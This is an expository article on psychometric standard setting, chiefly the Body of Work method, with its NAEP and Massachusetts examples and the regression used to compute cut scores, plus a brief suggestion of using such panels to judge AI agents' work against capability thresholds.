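# Body of Work and other whole-sample methods for setting cut scores, and their use on long AI agent tasks

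## Cut scores, and why some panels judge whole pieces of work

Standard setting is the procedure a testing agency uses to decide what score is good enough to pass, earn a licence, or count as proficient in a subject. The agency usually asks a panel of people who know the field to recommend a point on the score scale. On a multiple-choice test, the panel can go through the questions one at a time. This works poorly for essays, projects and portfolios, and since the early 1990s some American testing programs have had panelists sort real examinees' work into levels instead. The best-known method of this kind is called Body of Work.

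In 2011, American eighth and twelfth graders took a national writing test as part of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what students know. Each student wrote two pieces, such as one to persuade and one to convey an experience, and scorers marked each from 1 to 6. The board that governs NAEP wanted to report the results as Below Basic, Basic, Proficient or Advanced, which meant deciding where on a 300-point scale Proficient begins. *Developing Achievement Levels on the 2011 National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Bay, Dunn and colleagues, 2012) describes how 55 panelists met in St. Louis in February 2012 and sorted students' pairs of essays into the four categories. A little over half of the panelists were teachers, and a quarter came from the general public. The resulting cut score for Proficient was 173 in both grades.

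The categories already had written descriptions, but these were similarly worded. *The NAEP Writing Achievement Levels*, from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the agency that publishes the results, says that an eighth grader at Basic should "mostly accomplish" the purposes of the writing, and one at Proficient should "clearly accomplish" them. "Many" of the ideas should be well developed at Basic, and "most" at Proficient. Errors may get in the way of meaning at Basic but not at Proficient. A panelist with two essays on the screen, one rather better than the other, has to decide which description fits the pair.

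Small shifts in those decisions can noticeably change the share of students who reach a level. In the companion process report, Bay, Clough and colleagues (2012) give the twelfth-grade result after each of three rounds of sorting. The cut score for Proficient moved from 170 to 167 and then to 173, and the share of students at or above it went from 29.8 percent to 32.7 and then 26.8. Each panelist sorted the same 50 pairs of essays in the first two rounds and a new set of 50 pairs in the third, but the percentages describe the same students throughout. NCES reported 24 percent of students at Proficient in each grade and roughly another 3 percent at Advanced, the level above.

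### The basic terms

The number 173 is a cut score, the point on a score scale that separates two adjacent performance levels. A performance level is a named band of achievement, such as Basic or Proficient, and a level description is a written account of what work at that level shows. A work sample is all the work by one examinee that a panelist judges together, which in the writing test meant two essays. The literature on the Body of Work method uses the term "body of work" for a work sample, hence the method's name.

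Older texts use these terms less consistently. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, quote Michael Kane's distinction between the performance standard, which is a conception of adequate performance, and the passing score, which is its operational version on the scale. They add that many people use the two terms interchangeably. Hambleton, in *Setting Performance Standards on Educational Assessments and Criteria for Evaluating the Process*, grants that the distinction helps in studying validity but doesn't adopt it because so few colleagues had. The distinction is worth keeping because a panel can agree on how to describe adequate performance and still disagree about the passing score.

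Cizek and colleagues identify a problem with level descriptions. A vague description gives panelists little to work with, but a detailed one will be false of many of the students it covers. Students reach a level by total score, so a student may well lack some skill on the list or have one that belongs to the level above.

Panelists create the boundary between levels such as Basic and Proficient by translating a policy, usually in the form of level descriptions, into a place on the score scale. Cizek and colleagues report that measurement theorists have largely given up the idea that a true boundary exists for good panelists to find. The panel also only recommends a cut score, and a board of education or a licensing body decides. Nobody can therefore check a cut score against a correct value, but a testing agency can check whether the procedure was sound and whether it would give about the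 same number again. Hambleton stresses the second check: if a new panel of similar people would not arrive at similar cut scores, the validity of the ones in use suffers badly.

### Imagining the borderline examinee

The most thoroughly researched way to set a cut score goes back to a 1971 chapter by the psychometrician William Angoff. Each panelist pictures a group of examinees who only just belong in the higher level and estimates, for each question, what proportion of them would answer correctly. The sum of a panelist's estimates is the score such an examinee should earn, and the average of these sums across panelists is the cut score. Radwan and Rogers, in *A Critical Analysis of the Body of Work Method for Setting Cut-Scores*, object that nothing in panelists' daily work resembles estimating proportions for a hypothetical group, that the job becomes slow and hard to do consistently when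 a test needs several cut scores, and that the method is poorly suited to tasks worth several points. An essay marked from 1 to 6, for example, has no right answer, so panelists can't estimate how many examinees would get it right. The usual fix is the extended Angoff method, in which panelists estimate how many points the borderline examinee would earn on each open task. In an invented example from Cizek and colleagues, panelists' estimates for eight tasks worth up to 4 points each average 2.69, which gives a cut score of about 21 out of 32. On a test of two essays, each panelist would make only two estimates, and both would be guesses about how a scorer would mark an essay that nobody has written.

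How much this harms the results is less clear than the complaint suggests. Cizek and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Impara and Plake in which even teachers who knew both the test and the students were not very accurate at predicting how borderline students would do on a question. That is fairly direct evidence that the task is hard. But a year earlier, the same two researchers had asked panelists to think of one real borderline student and say only yes or no to whether that student would answer each question correctly. The final cut score was much the same as under a standard Angoff procedure. The ratings varied less with the yes-or-no version, though a 2002 study by Chinn and Hertz found that they varied more. Even if the individual judgments are hard, they may average out to a usable cut score over dozens of questions. A test with two essays leaves very little to average over, which seems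 to be the better argument for using a different method.

Bookmark, another item-by-item method, partly solves this problem. Panelists receive a booklet of the test's questions in order of difficulty and place a marker where a borderline examinee's chance of success drops below about two in three. An open task appears once for each score point, each time with a sample response. Panelists therefore see some real work, but they still have to imagine the borderline examinee.

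### What panelists judge, and how much of it at once

Hambleton sorts the methods by what panelists review, which may be the test questions and scoring guides, examinees' work, profiles of examinees' scores, or the examinees themselves. *A System of Performance Standards* (2016), a policy review from the National Center for the Improvement of Educational Assessment (NCEIA), repeats this scheme, with Angoff under test material and Body of Work under examinees' work.

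The methods differ mainly in whether panelists judge the test or the work. A panelist who judges the test predicts what a certain kind of person would do with a question, while one who judges work matches an actual performance to a description, which is close to what teachers do when they grade. An agency can run an Angoff panel before anyone has taken the test, but a panel that sorts work needs finished and scored samples from along the scale.

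An older scheme sorts standard-setting methods into only two classes, test-centered and examinee-centered, which can blur the difference between judging work and judging people. *Applying a Contrasting Groups Standard Setting Methodology to a Large-Scale Performance Assessment* (Evans, 2023) describes a New Hampshire program that used the contrasting groups method. Teachers placed each of their own students in one of four levels, based on having known them for a whole year. A Body of Work panelist has typically never met the student and has only the sample to judge from.

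The other distinction is how much the panelist judges at once. Two students might each score a total of 7 points on a pair of essays, one with a 4 and a 3, the other with a 5 and a 2. In whole-sample judgment, the panelist reads both of a student's essays and gives the pair one classification, deciding how far the stronger essay makes up for the weaker one. In component judgment, panelists classify responses to each task separately, and a formula fixed in advance combines the results, which determines how far strength on one task offsets weakness on the other. Both approaches can produce a single cut score for the whole test.

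In Body of Work, panelists judge whole samples of work. They judge components instead in analytic judgment, which Barbara Plake and Ronald Hambleton developed, and in paper selection, where they look for papers that represent borderline performance on a task. Cizek and colleagues call all of these methods "holistic" because panelists consider more than one item at a time, but they note that the developers of analytic judgment chose the opposite word and that the methods are hard to classify. They do separate the component-based methods from booklet classification, a close relative of Body of Work in which panelists sort entire test booklets.

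| Method | What panelists judge | How much at once |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff, Bookmark | Test questions | One question |
| Analytic judgment | Examinees' work | One task or component |
| Paper selection | Examinees' work | One task |
| Booklet classification | Examinees' work | One whole test booklet |
| Body of Work | Examinees' work | Everything in the work sample |
| Contrasting groups | Examinees themselves | The person, as the teacher knows them |

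The amount of material panelists judge for each student varies widely. The eighth-grade mathematics test in Massachusetts, one of the early uses that Radwan and Rogers describe, had six open questions, five short-answer questions and 21 multiple-choice questions, and panelists had to consider them together. In the large portfolio programs, according to the Hoover Institution's *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform*, a portfolio held roughly three to seven pieces of classroom work. Olson, Mead and Payne (2002), in *A Report of a Standard Setting Method for Alternate Assessments*, applied the method to portfolios of students with significant disabilities, which could include videotapes, audio recordings, photographs, checklists and interviews.

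In that last case the panelists did not see all of the work. The two committees, eleven people in all, had three days, so the organizers cut each portfolio down to one entry per content strand and showed 15 portfolios for each grade and subject. They chose entries whose scores tracked the full portfolio's score as closely as possible, and gave the committees one complete portfolio per grade and subject as an illustration. This was a sensible way to save time, but it meant that the panelists were mostly judging the organizers' selections rather than whole portfolios. The longer the work, the harder it is to avoid such selection.

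### Where the methods came from

Evans, following a later account by Neal Kingston and Gail Tiemann, traces Body of Work to work on portfolios and other collections of complex tasks in Kentucky and for other clients of Advanced Systems, a testing company that later became Measured Progress and then Cognia. Radwan and Rogers date the first version to Maine in 1993. Stuart Kahl and three colleagues described the approach in a 1995 paper. Bay and colleagues credit that paper for a method made specifically for open-response tests. Massachusetts and New Hampshire adopted Body of Work, and in Massachusetts 209 panelists set cut scores in 12 subject areas.

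Two changes in testing created demand for whole-sample methods. Tests were using more open-ended tasks, partly because critics argued that multiple-choice testing narrowed what schools taught. States also needed more than one cut score per test. NAEP had made the levels Basic, Proficient and Advanced familiar, and the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to define levels with those names.

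The methods took their standard form in 2001, in a handbook that Gregory Cizek edited. Kingston, Kahl, Kevin Sweeney and Luz Bay wrote its chapter on Body of Work, Plake and Hambleton wrote the one on analytic judgment, and Susan Loomis and Mary Lyn Bourque described paper selection and booklet classification. In his own chapter, Hambleton cautioned that methods for essays and performance tasks were less well developed than those for multiple-choice tests, and that nobody had fully researched or validated any of them.

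Some of the later praise for Body of Work deserves less weight because of its source. Bay and colleagues call it the method "deemed most appropriate" for writing assessments, but they were writing for Measured Progress, and in the same passage they call it the company's flagship method. Other methods also remain in use. Maine, where Body of Work began, set the cut scores on its science test with a modified Bookmark procedure, according to the Maine Department of Education's *Maine Science Assessment Standard Setting Abridged Report* (2025).

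### From students' work to agents' work

AI developers and evaluators now face a similar decision, called a capability determination, about whether a given model has reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards or limits once a model reaches it. In an agentic task, an AI system works over many steps with tools, without a person directing each step, for example to find and repair a fault in a large piece of software. The work it leaves behind is more like a portfolio than an answer sheet.

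A capability threshold, like a level description, is a written description, and someone has to decide whether a particular body of work meets it. The panelists in St. Louis made that decision about pairs of essays. Could a panel of experts classify AI agents' work the way other panels classify students' work, and would a second panel set the cutoff in the same place?

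## How a Body of Work panel is run

The 16 panelists who set cut scores for the Massachusetts grade 8 mathematics test read completed tests and sorted them into performance levels. Before they met, others had described the levels, scored the tests and chosen which ones the panel would see. Radwan and Rogers, drawing on the 2001 handbook chapter, describe this panel's procedure step by step, as well as the simpler one that later replaced it. The test had six open questions worth up to 4 points each and 26 other questions worth 1 point each, for a maximum score of 50.

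### Describing the levels and scoring the work

Policymakers choose the performance levels and write a general description of each. Massachusetts had four levels. A Proficient student has a solid grasp of challenging material and can solve many kinds of problems, while a student at the next level down, Needs Improvement, has a partial grasp and can solve some simple ones. These descriptions are too general for sorting mathematics tests, so teachers and university faculty add specific statements of what a student at each level should know and do in that grade and subject. A state that wants three levels in reading and mathematics for grades 3 to 8 needs 36 descriptions, according to Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*.

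Cizek and colleagues advise having a separate committee write the descriptions, and a policymaking body approve them, before the panel meets. In the exercise Olson and colleagues ran, the committees sorting portfolios of students with significant disabilities instead worked from drafts and changed the wording as they went. This probably brought the descriptions closer to real portfolios. But it also meant that panelists had first judged some samples against wording that later changed, so it was important that they reviewed their classifications afterwards.

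Scorers mark all the work before the panel sees any of it. Two trained readers scored each portfolio independently, and a third stepped in when their scores were more than one point apart. Scorers follow a guide to award points for particular features, which is a different job from classifying a whole sample. Many of the portfolio panelists had also been scorers, and Olson and colleagues report that these panelists were tempted to go back to scoring whenever they were unsure how to classify a sample.

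### Choosing the samples

In Massachusetts, the organizers sorted completed tests by total score into pinpointing folders. Each folder held five tests at each of four adjacent scores. Folder 2, for example, had five tests at each score from 43 to 46. Ten folders, holding 200 tests in all, covered the range from the top of the scale down to roughly what a student could get by guessing. The organizers estimated that score as a quarter of the number of multiple-choice questions plus one point for each open question, which is about 11 points for this test. The top folder in such a set often has to span more than four scores because too few students score that high.

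The organizers then made a range-finding folder of 30 tests by taking three from each pinpointing folder, the best test at its highest score and the two weakest at its lowest score. This let a panelist see the whole scale without reading all 200 tests. A training folder held five tests, the top one from every second pinpointing folder.

Not every test was eligible. To make the panelists' job simpler, the organizers left out tests of uneven quality, and the state's technical report for 2001 gives the kind of rules they used:

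- A student's marks on the open questions could differ by no more than one point from highest to lowest.
- If there was a writing prompt, both scorers had to have given it the same mark.
- The multiple-choice score had to be close to the one predicted from the open questions, with a regression residual of no more than 0.50.

Suppose two students each earn 18 points on the six open questions, one with six 3s and the other with four 4s and two 1s. Under these rules the panel might see the first student's test but would never see the second's. Panelists therefore don't have to decide how far excellent answers make up for poor ones, and each total score represents a recognizable quality of work. But the screening also removes the cases in which judging the whole test might give a different result from adding up the marks. The cut score still applies to students with uneven work, although no panelist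 has considered a test like theirs. Radwan and Rogers call the folders a representative sample of students' tests, but the folders represent only the range of scores and not the variety of students at each score.

Olson and colleagues also looked for consistent work, but using portfolios caused problems that a uniform test would not have. A few schools supplied many of the most consistent portfolios, so the organizers limited how many could come from one school. Low-scoring portfolios often contained entries that scorers could not score. The organizers kept some of these, since leaving them out would have made weak portfolios look better than they were. Two people who had not assembled the samples then separately checked that the quality of the work rose with the score, and the organizers replaced any sample that either of them doubted.

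### Training the panel

Massachusetts had 209 panelists across all subjects. About half were classroom teachers, about a fifth were administrators, and 17 percent were business people. The rest came from higher education, school committees and government.

Panelists begin by taking the test and marking their own answers, which they don't have to show anyone. Massachusetts asked its panelists to do this before they arrived, but they tended not to. The method's developers now recommend doing it on site, as do Radwan and Rogers. A facilitator then goes through the questions, the scoring guides and the level descriptions with the panelists.

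Each panelist then ranks the five training tests by quality and compares that ranking with the ranking by score. The group discusses the differences. This helps panelists notice things they missed, but it also suggests to anyone who honestly disagrees with the scorers that the scorers' order is right. Finally, panelists assign each of the five tests to a level, the facilitator shows everyone the results, and the group tries to reach consensus.

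The range-finding folder also includes the training tests. Panelists copy their earlier classifications onto the new form and may change them. The group has therefore already discussed five of the 30 range-finding tests, so agreement on those five is weaker evidence that panelists would have classified them the same way independently.

### Range-finding and pinpointing

In range-finding, panelists classify the remaining 25 tests individually. The facilitator displays the results and the group discusses them. Each panelist then privately revises any classifications they now think are wrong, and doesn't have to agree with the majority.

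The organizers use the revised classifications to decide which pinpointing folders to bring out. If more than two-thirds of the panelists agree on the level of the three tests taken from a folder, they treat the folder as settled. On a panel of 16, that takes at least 11 votes. If fewer agree, they assume the folder lies near a cut score and give panelists all 20 of its tests.

The votes on the top three folders show how this worked. Test 1 is the best at the folder's highest score, and tests 19 and 20 are the two weakest at its lowest score.

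| Folder | Test | Votes for Advanced | Votes for Proficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 19 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 19 and 20 | at most 5 each | at least 11 each |

Folder 1 was clearly Advanced and Folder 3 clearly Proficient, so the organizers selected Folder 2 for pinpointing. Each of its three tests fell one vote short of the two-thirds mark. One more vote for the majority rating on each would have made the best test Advanced and the other two Proficient, so the boundary would still have been inside the folder.

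Two-thirds is a fairly relaxed standard. In Zieky and Perie's illustration, the uncertain zone includes every score at which even one panelist disagrees with the others. Under that rule, Massachusetts would also have sent Folder 1 to pinpointing, because two panelists rated one of its tests Proficient and four rated another Proficient. A stricter rule gives panelists more to read, but it makes them less likely to skip part of the scale where they really are divided.

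For pinpointing, the panel splits into one subgroup per cut score, and the selected folders rotate among the subgroups until everyone has seen every folder. Panelists now choose between two levels, in this case Advanced and Proficient, and can write a comment if they think neither fits. With 16 panelists and five tests at each score, Folder 2 produced 80 classifications per score. At 46 points, 72 of the 80 were Advanced. That number fell to 58 at 45 points and to 46 at 44 points. The panel was still divided at 43 points, where the published votes don't add up to 80. A logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a higher classification rises with the score, put the cut score at 42.7, so students with 43 points or more counted as Advanced.

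These votes differ noticeably from the range-finding votes on similar work. In range-finding, only 10 of the 16 panelists put the best test at 46 points in Advanced, but in pinpointing 90 percent of the classifications at that score were Advanced. Discussion or practice may have changed the panelists' minds, or seeing 20 similar tests side by side may have helped.

Other organizers narrow the range of scores without fixed folders. Cizek and colleagues give the example of a 50-point language arts test for which 20 panelists classified 40 samples. If nobody places a sample scoring below 17 in Basic, the organizers can drop everything at 16 and under and add samples close to the likely cut scores for the next round. A third round can narrow the range again. Panelists still disagreed considerably after the first round, with some samples labeled Basic scoring as high as others labeled Advanced.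 Some panelists classified more samples than others. Together they entered 360 classifications, an average of 18 of the 40 samples each.

### Whether panelists know the scores

Massachusetts panelists could learn a lot about the scores from their materials. Each open answer had its mark next to it, and a plus or minus sign showed whether the student had answered each multiple-choice question correctly. The range-finding folder was ordered by total score, and the form for recording classifications listed the tests from high to low. A panelist who found a test hard to place could look at the tests next to it or add up the marks.

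In the version Cizek and colleagues describe, panelists classify the samples without knowing their scores. They usually receive score data after the first round, and after the second they learn what share of students would reach each level. In Zieky and Perie's version, panelists learn the training samples' scores when they discuss those samples, but the organizers hide all other scores until the end of the session.

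Panelists can infer hidden scores if the samples are presented in score order. Olson and colleagues gave committees 15 portfolios in score order for each grade and subject, without telling them about the order or the scores. After several rounds over three days, the panelists had plainly worked out the order. They stopped classifying each portfolio separately and looked for the point where one level changed to the next, much as in a Bookmark exercise. Olson and colleagues report that the classifications became more consistent, "at least superficially". They recommend presenting the samples in random order unless the organizers intend to run a Bookmark exercise and explain the order to everyone.

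The same doubt applies to the votes in Massachusetts. The steady shift from Advanced to Proficient across the three folders could come from 16 people reading the work and seeing its quality decline. But panelists who knew the order and only had to choose where to switch would probably have produced roughly the same pattern. We can't tell which happened from the votes alone, so anyone who wants to treat agreement as evidence about the work would do better to hide the scores and shuffle the samples.

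### Dropping the pinpointing round

The pinpointing folders took considerable time and money to assemble and print, and using them added a day to the meeting. The method's developers therefore recalculated the cut scores from the range-finding classifications alone. The cut score for Advanced moved by 0.1 of a point, the one for Proficient moved by 0.3, and the lowest of the three didn't change.

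After that, the developers dropped pinpointing. In the later version, the range-finding folder has two or three tests at every score from the guessing level to the top, and panelists go through it twice with a discussion in between. Radwan and Rogers conclude that the change made the method more practical without making it less accurate. The evidence for this is limited, because the recalculation used votes from people who had gone through the original procedure, with its sparser folder. It shows that an extra round made little difference to that result, but not how close a new panel using the new folder would come to it.

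The later version may not reduce reading much. On a test like the Massachusetts one, the new folder would hold two or three samples at each of about 40 scores, or 80 to 120 tests. Under the original procedure, a panelist who needed one pinpointing folder for each of the three cut scores would have read about 81 different tests. Organizers do avoid preparing 200 tests in separate folders and meeting for an extra day. Radwan and Rogers still think the new folder is too large. They suggest starting with every other score, then filling in the missing ones once the approximate cut scores are known.

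Some programs also can't supply a sample at every score. Olson and colleagues could choose from all of the state's portfolios, about 250 per grade, but many parts of the score range had few or none. They ran range-finding without pinpointing, partly because they had too few portfolios and partly because they had too little time. Neighboring samples were sometimes far apart in score, so even when panelists agreed that the level changed between two of them, the cut score could have gone in any of several places. Some panelists also came to think that the cut score depended on whether they moved a single portfolio up or down.

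### Adding construct maps

In *A Body of Work Standard-Setting Method With Construct Maps*, Wyse, Bunch and colleagues (2014) tried to address these score gaps, along with inconsistent panelists and a procedure that people found hard to follow. A construct map is an ordered picture of the score scale that shows level descriptions, possible cut scores and test data together. In principle, panelists can use it to consider scores that have no work sample. It should also help them notice when they have put a lower-scoring sample in Proficient and a higher-scoring one in Basic.

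Wyse and colleagues used the method to set cut scores for two school testing programs in a large Midwestern state, and compared the results with an ordinary Body of Work exercise held earlier for one of the programs. They found strong procedural evidence that the new exercise was sound, strong internal evidence, such as consistency among panelists, and strong external evidence from comparisons with other results. This is encouraging evidence that the method can work in a real program, but weaker evidence that the maps caused any improvement, because more than the maps may have changed since the earlier exercise.

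Some defenders of the original method doubted that it needed construct maps. Wyse had already proposed using the maps across several standard-setting methods. Tiemann, Loughran and Kingston (2013) replied in *Commentary on 'Construct Maps as a Foundation for Standard Setting'* that the maps were a powerful aid, but that good practice could avoid or reduce the same problems without them. They also thought that Wyse had misunderstood parts of Body of Work. Kingston had a stake in the answer as lead author on the 2001 chapter, but the objection is reasonable. Random order and a fuller set of samples would address at least some of the problems Olson and colleagues had. To find out what the maps add, someone would have to run two similar panels on the same work, one with maps and one without.

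### Current use and cost

Massachusetts has used Body of Work for some of its tests, but not all. In August 2025, 24 educators met for three days and used a modified Angoff method to set achievement levels for grade 8 civics, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *MCAS Grade 8 Civics Standard Setting Technical Report* (2025). Unfamiliarity with Body of Work is very unlikely to have been the reason, because the state's partner was Cognia, the successor to the company that developed it. One test is little evidence of how widely states use the method. Zieky and Perie consider Body of Work best suited to tests made up mostly of open questions, and a state may well choose different methods for different tests.

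Some of the time a Body of Work panel takes would be needed for any method that uses a panel. Zieky and Perie give the example of reading and mathematics in grades 3 to 8, with a separate panel for each subject and grade. Twelve two-day meetings with 13 panelists each take 312 panelist-days. Four staff members at every meeting add 96 staff-days, not counting the time to write up the results.

Body of Work also requires organizers to find and prepare samples. According to Cizek and colleagues, facilitators may review as many as 1,000 scored samples to choose 40 or 50. If each of the 16 Massachusetts panelists had their own copy of the range-finding folder, the organizers needed 480 copies of tests for that folder alone. Software can do some of this work, and the National Assessment Governing Board records that Measured Progress built a computerized process for the 2011 national writing panels.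 But people still have to find suitable samples, and panelists still have to read them. Radwan and Rogers rated the original procedure 1 out of 3 for ease of implementation and the later version 2 out of 3.

Long work samples are harder to read in the time available. In the portfolio exercise, the literacy committee had five members and had to cover 60 portfolios across four grades in three days, even after the portfolios had been shortened. The members also worried about what had been removed, because the level descriptions referred to the number of settings in which a student could function, and a shortened portfolio might not show them all. The organizers assured them they had tried to preserve this information, but the panelists remained uneasy.

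## Turning classifications into a cut score

After a panel finishes sorting, each work sample has a score and a list of classifications. The classifications rarely switch from one level to the next at a single score. For example, a panelist may put a sample with 41 points in Proficient and another with 43 in Basic. Body of Work organizers use logistic regression to find the cut score for each level, which is the score at which a sample is as likely to be placed at or above that level as below it.

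### The standard calculation

Four performance levels need three cut scores, and the analyst calculates each one separately. For the Proficient cut score, a classification counts as 1 if the panelist chose Proficient or Advanced, and as 0 otherwise. For the Basic cut score, every level except Below Basic counts as 1, and for the Advanced cut score, only Advanced does. Bay and colleagues coded the 2011 NAEP writing classifications this way. A single regression could model all four levels at once, but it would need extra assumptions about how the levels relate.

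Let p be the probability that a sample with a given score gets a 1. The odds are p divided by 1 − p, and the model assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with the score:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score

Here a is the intercept and b is the slope. The plot of p against the score is an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1. When p is 0.5, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so a + b × score = 0 and the cut score is −a/b. Radwan and Rogers mistakenly call a the slope and b the intercept, and Bay and colleagues do the same in one sentence. Their equations are right, but a reader who relied on these names would invert the fraction.

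Suppose nine panelists each classify four samples. These votes are invented:

| Score of the sample | Votes for Proficient or above | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1 of 9 | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| 38 | 3 of 9 | 1/2 | −0.69 |
| 42 | 6 of 9 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 46 | 8 of 9 | 8 | 2.08 |

Each extra 4 points multiplies the odds by 4, which adds 1.386 to the log odds. The slope b is therefore 1.386 / 4, or 0.3466, and the matching value of a is −13.863. Dividing 13.863 by 0.3466 gives a cut score of 40. Real votes won't fall exactly on a curve like this, so software finds the a and b that make the observed classifications most probable.

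The same equation gave Massachusetts its cut score of 42.7 for Advanced, but the published votes suggest a slightly higher one. Most classifications at 44 points were Advanced, but at 43 points Radwan and Rogers list 29 votes for Advanced and 34 for Proficient, so the curve should cross one-half between 43 and 44. The 17 votes missing from the 43-point row or classifications from other folders could explain the difference. The difference matters because a cut score of 43.5 would have raised the lowest mark for Advanced by a point.

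Rounding can have the same effect, since students on this test get whole-number scores. In another illustration, Radwan and Rogers round a cut score of 20.5 down to 20. A student with 20 points then passes, although on the curve, work with that score has a slightly less than even chance of being classified as passing.

### What the slope means

Two panels can arrive at the same cut score with different degrees of certainty. The cut score is 40 when a = −20 and b = 0.5, and also when a = −10 and b = 0.25. But a sample scored 42 has log odds of 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so a panelist would place it above the cut with probability 0.73 under the steeper slope and 0.62 under the shallower one.

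The slope also determines how wide the doubtful zone is. The probability lies between one-quarter and three-quarters for scores within 1.1/b points of the cut score. That is about 2 points on either side with the steeper slope and more than 4 with the shallower one.

A shallow slope can come from panelists who are individually unsure or from confident panelists who disagree with each other. If five of ten panelists switch from Basic to Proficient at exactly 36 points and the other five at exactly 44, every sample between those scores gets five votes each way. A single curve fitted to all the votes would have a shallow slope and put the cut score near 40, although no panelist thinks the boundary is there.

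### One curve per panelist, or one for everyone

An analyst can keep those two situations apart by fitting a separate curve to each panelist's classifications and then combining the cut scores. Bay and colleagues did this in 2011 and took the median, because one very strict or lenient panelist can't move it far. If five panelists' cut scores are 38, 39, 40, 41 and 52, the median is 40 and the mean is 42.

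The median works less well when a panel is split. If six panelists switch at 36 and four at 44, the median is 36, the same as it would be without the four. The mean is 39.2. Choosing between them means deciding how much a minority's view of the standard should count, and it's better to decide that before anyone has seen the results.

Pooling fits one regression to all the panelists' votes. This gives a stable curve even when each panelist has classified only a few samples. But an ordinary pooled regression treats the votes as independent, when in fact each panelist casts many votes and the panelists classify the same samples. For example, nearly every panelist will give a high classification to an essay that reads much better than its score suggests.

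A generalized linear mixed model can fit all the votes together while accounting for votes that share a panelist or sample. The technical advisers to the 2011 project asked for this comparison after the panels had met. Bay and colleagues found that the mixed models lowered five of the six cut scores by 1 to 3 points and left the sixth unchanged.

The largest change was in the twelfth-grade Proficient cut score, which fell from 173 to 170. On the 2011 score distribution, that would have raised the share of students at Proficient or above from 27 percent to about 30 percent. Bay and colleagues call the differences very small because they are within one standard error of the cut scores. But that standard error describes how much the cut scores might change with different panelists, and both calculations used the same panelists' votes. The 3-point difference therefore comes from the choice of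 model, even if it is smaller than the uncertainty from other sources.

### Why one-half

Bay and colleagues justify the 0.5 criterion by arguing that a panelist who classified at random would have a 0.5 probability of placing work at or above the level. They take any higher probability to show that the panelist meant to place it there.

This argument doesn't fit a choice among four levels. Someone who picked a level at random would choose Basic or higher three-quarters of the time, Proficient or higher half the time, and Advanced one-quarter of the time. A simpler reason to use 0.5 is that the higher classification becomes the more likely one at that point, which suits a program that considers it equally bad to place work too high and too low.

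A program that worried more about placing work too high could require a probability of two-thirds, or odds of 2. This would raise the cut score by 0.693/b, which is 1.4 points when the slope b is 0.5 and 2.8 points when it is 0.25. The choice of criterion therefore matters more when the panel agrees less closely.

### How the samples are spread over the scale

Bay and colleagues spread the 2011 essay pairs evenly over the score range, so very weak and very strong writing was much more common in the set than among students. This doesn't bias a logistic regression if the true pattern has the shape the model assumes. The regression estimates the chance of a classification at each score, so adding samples at one score only makes that part of the curve more precise. But the true pattern may not have exactly that shape, and then samples far from the cut score can shift the curve and the cut score.

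In the pinpointing round of its pilot study, the 2011 project showed panelists only samples close to each cut score, 15 apiece, and Bay and colleagues report that the resulting cut scores were very unstable. The probability changes little over a narrow range of scores, so 15 classifications can't determine the slope well, and dividing by a poorly estimated slope magnifies any error. Massachusetts also used a narrow range for pinpointing, but it had 80 classifications at each score, while each panelist's cut score in the pilot depended on that panelist's 15 classifications alone.

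The advisers considered two repairs. The first was to use all 45 pinpointing samples for every cut score, but panelists had only said whether a sample was below Proficient, for example, not whether it was Basic or Below Basic. The second was to combine the pinpointing votes with those from the previous round, but this would have tied panelists to their earlier votes even if they had since changed their understanding of the levels. The advisers rejected both and replaced pinpointing with a new set of 50 samples from the whole range.

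### Four calculations from 1998

In 1998, NAEP field-tested a whole-sample method for writing called booklet classification. Calculating the cut scores was one of the main reasons it dropped the method. Panelists sorted students' booklets into seven categories: Below Basic, plus a borderline and a main category for each of Basic, Proficient and Advanced. *Developing Achievement Levels on the 1998 NAEP in Civics and Writing* (Chen, Loomis and Fisher, 2000) describes four ways of turning these classifications into cut scores.

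The collapsed-categories calculation merged each borderline category into its level. The cut score was then the point that put the fewest booklets on the wrong side, counting only booklets in the two levels it separated. The average-borderline calculation took the mean score of the booklets in the borderline category. A third calculation averaged these two results, with weights based on the number of booklets used for each, so the borderline booklets counted twice.

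Cubic regression instead fitted a curve that predicted a booklet's score from its category, numbered 1 to 7. Borderline Proficient was category 4, for example, so the curve's height at 4 gave the Proficient cut score. A curve, unlike a straight line, allows the categories to be unequally spaced on the score scale.

One group's second-round classifications gave these cut scores for Proficient, on a scale with a mean of 155 and a standard deviation of 14:

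| Calculation | Proficient cut score |
|---|---|
| Collapsed categories | 151.9 |
| Weighted combination | 156.8 |
| Cubic regression | 167.4 |
| Average borderline | 169.5 |

The highest and lowest of the four cut scores are one and a quarter standard deviations apart. If students' scores were normally distributed, about 59 percent would reach Proficient under the lowest and 15 percent under the highest. The group was small, and some of the averages Chen and colleagues report come from fewer than ten panelists, but that doesn't explain the gap, because all four calculations used the same group's classifications.

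Loomis, Hanick and colleagues (2000), in *Developing Achievement Levels for the 1998 NAEP in Writing Interim Report*, say that the cut scores from borderline booklets should in theory have been about the same as those from all booklets. That would be true if the borderline were a single point. If panelists treat it as a band several points wide, the average-borderline calculation gives the middle of the band, while collapsing the categories gives its lower edge. The average-borderline cut score would then be higher, as it was for Basic and Proficient. It was lower for Advanced, so the width of the band can't be the whole explanation.

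The average-borderline figure and the cubic curve also depend heavily on which booklets the organizers picked, because both are calculated from the scores of booklets that panelists put in a category. If the organizers add more booklets from the upper part of the borderline band, both results go up, even though the panelists' standard is the same. Logistic regression largely avoids this because it predicts the classification from the score. It wasn't among the trial's four calculations, so we don't know what result it would have given there.

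According to Chen and colleagues, the advisers thought that collapsing the categories and using cubic regression were both "unsound practices", and they couldn't agree on which calculation to use. The panelists had already received feedback based on the weighted combination, one of four calculations that gave quite different results. Loomis and colleagues report that NAEP dropped booklet classification because there was no reliable way to compute the cut scores, and also because the method took so much work to organize and had produced higher cut scores than other methods in earlier studies.

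### Two standard errors

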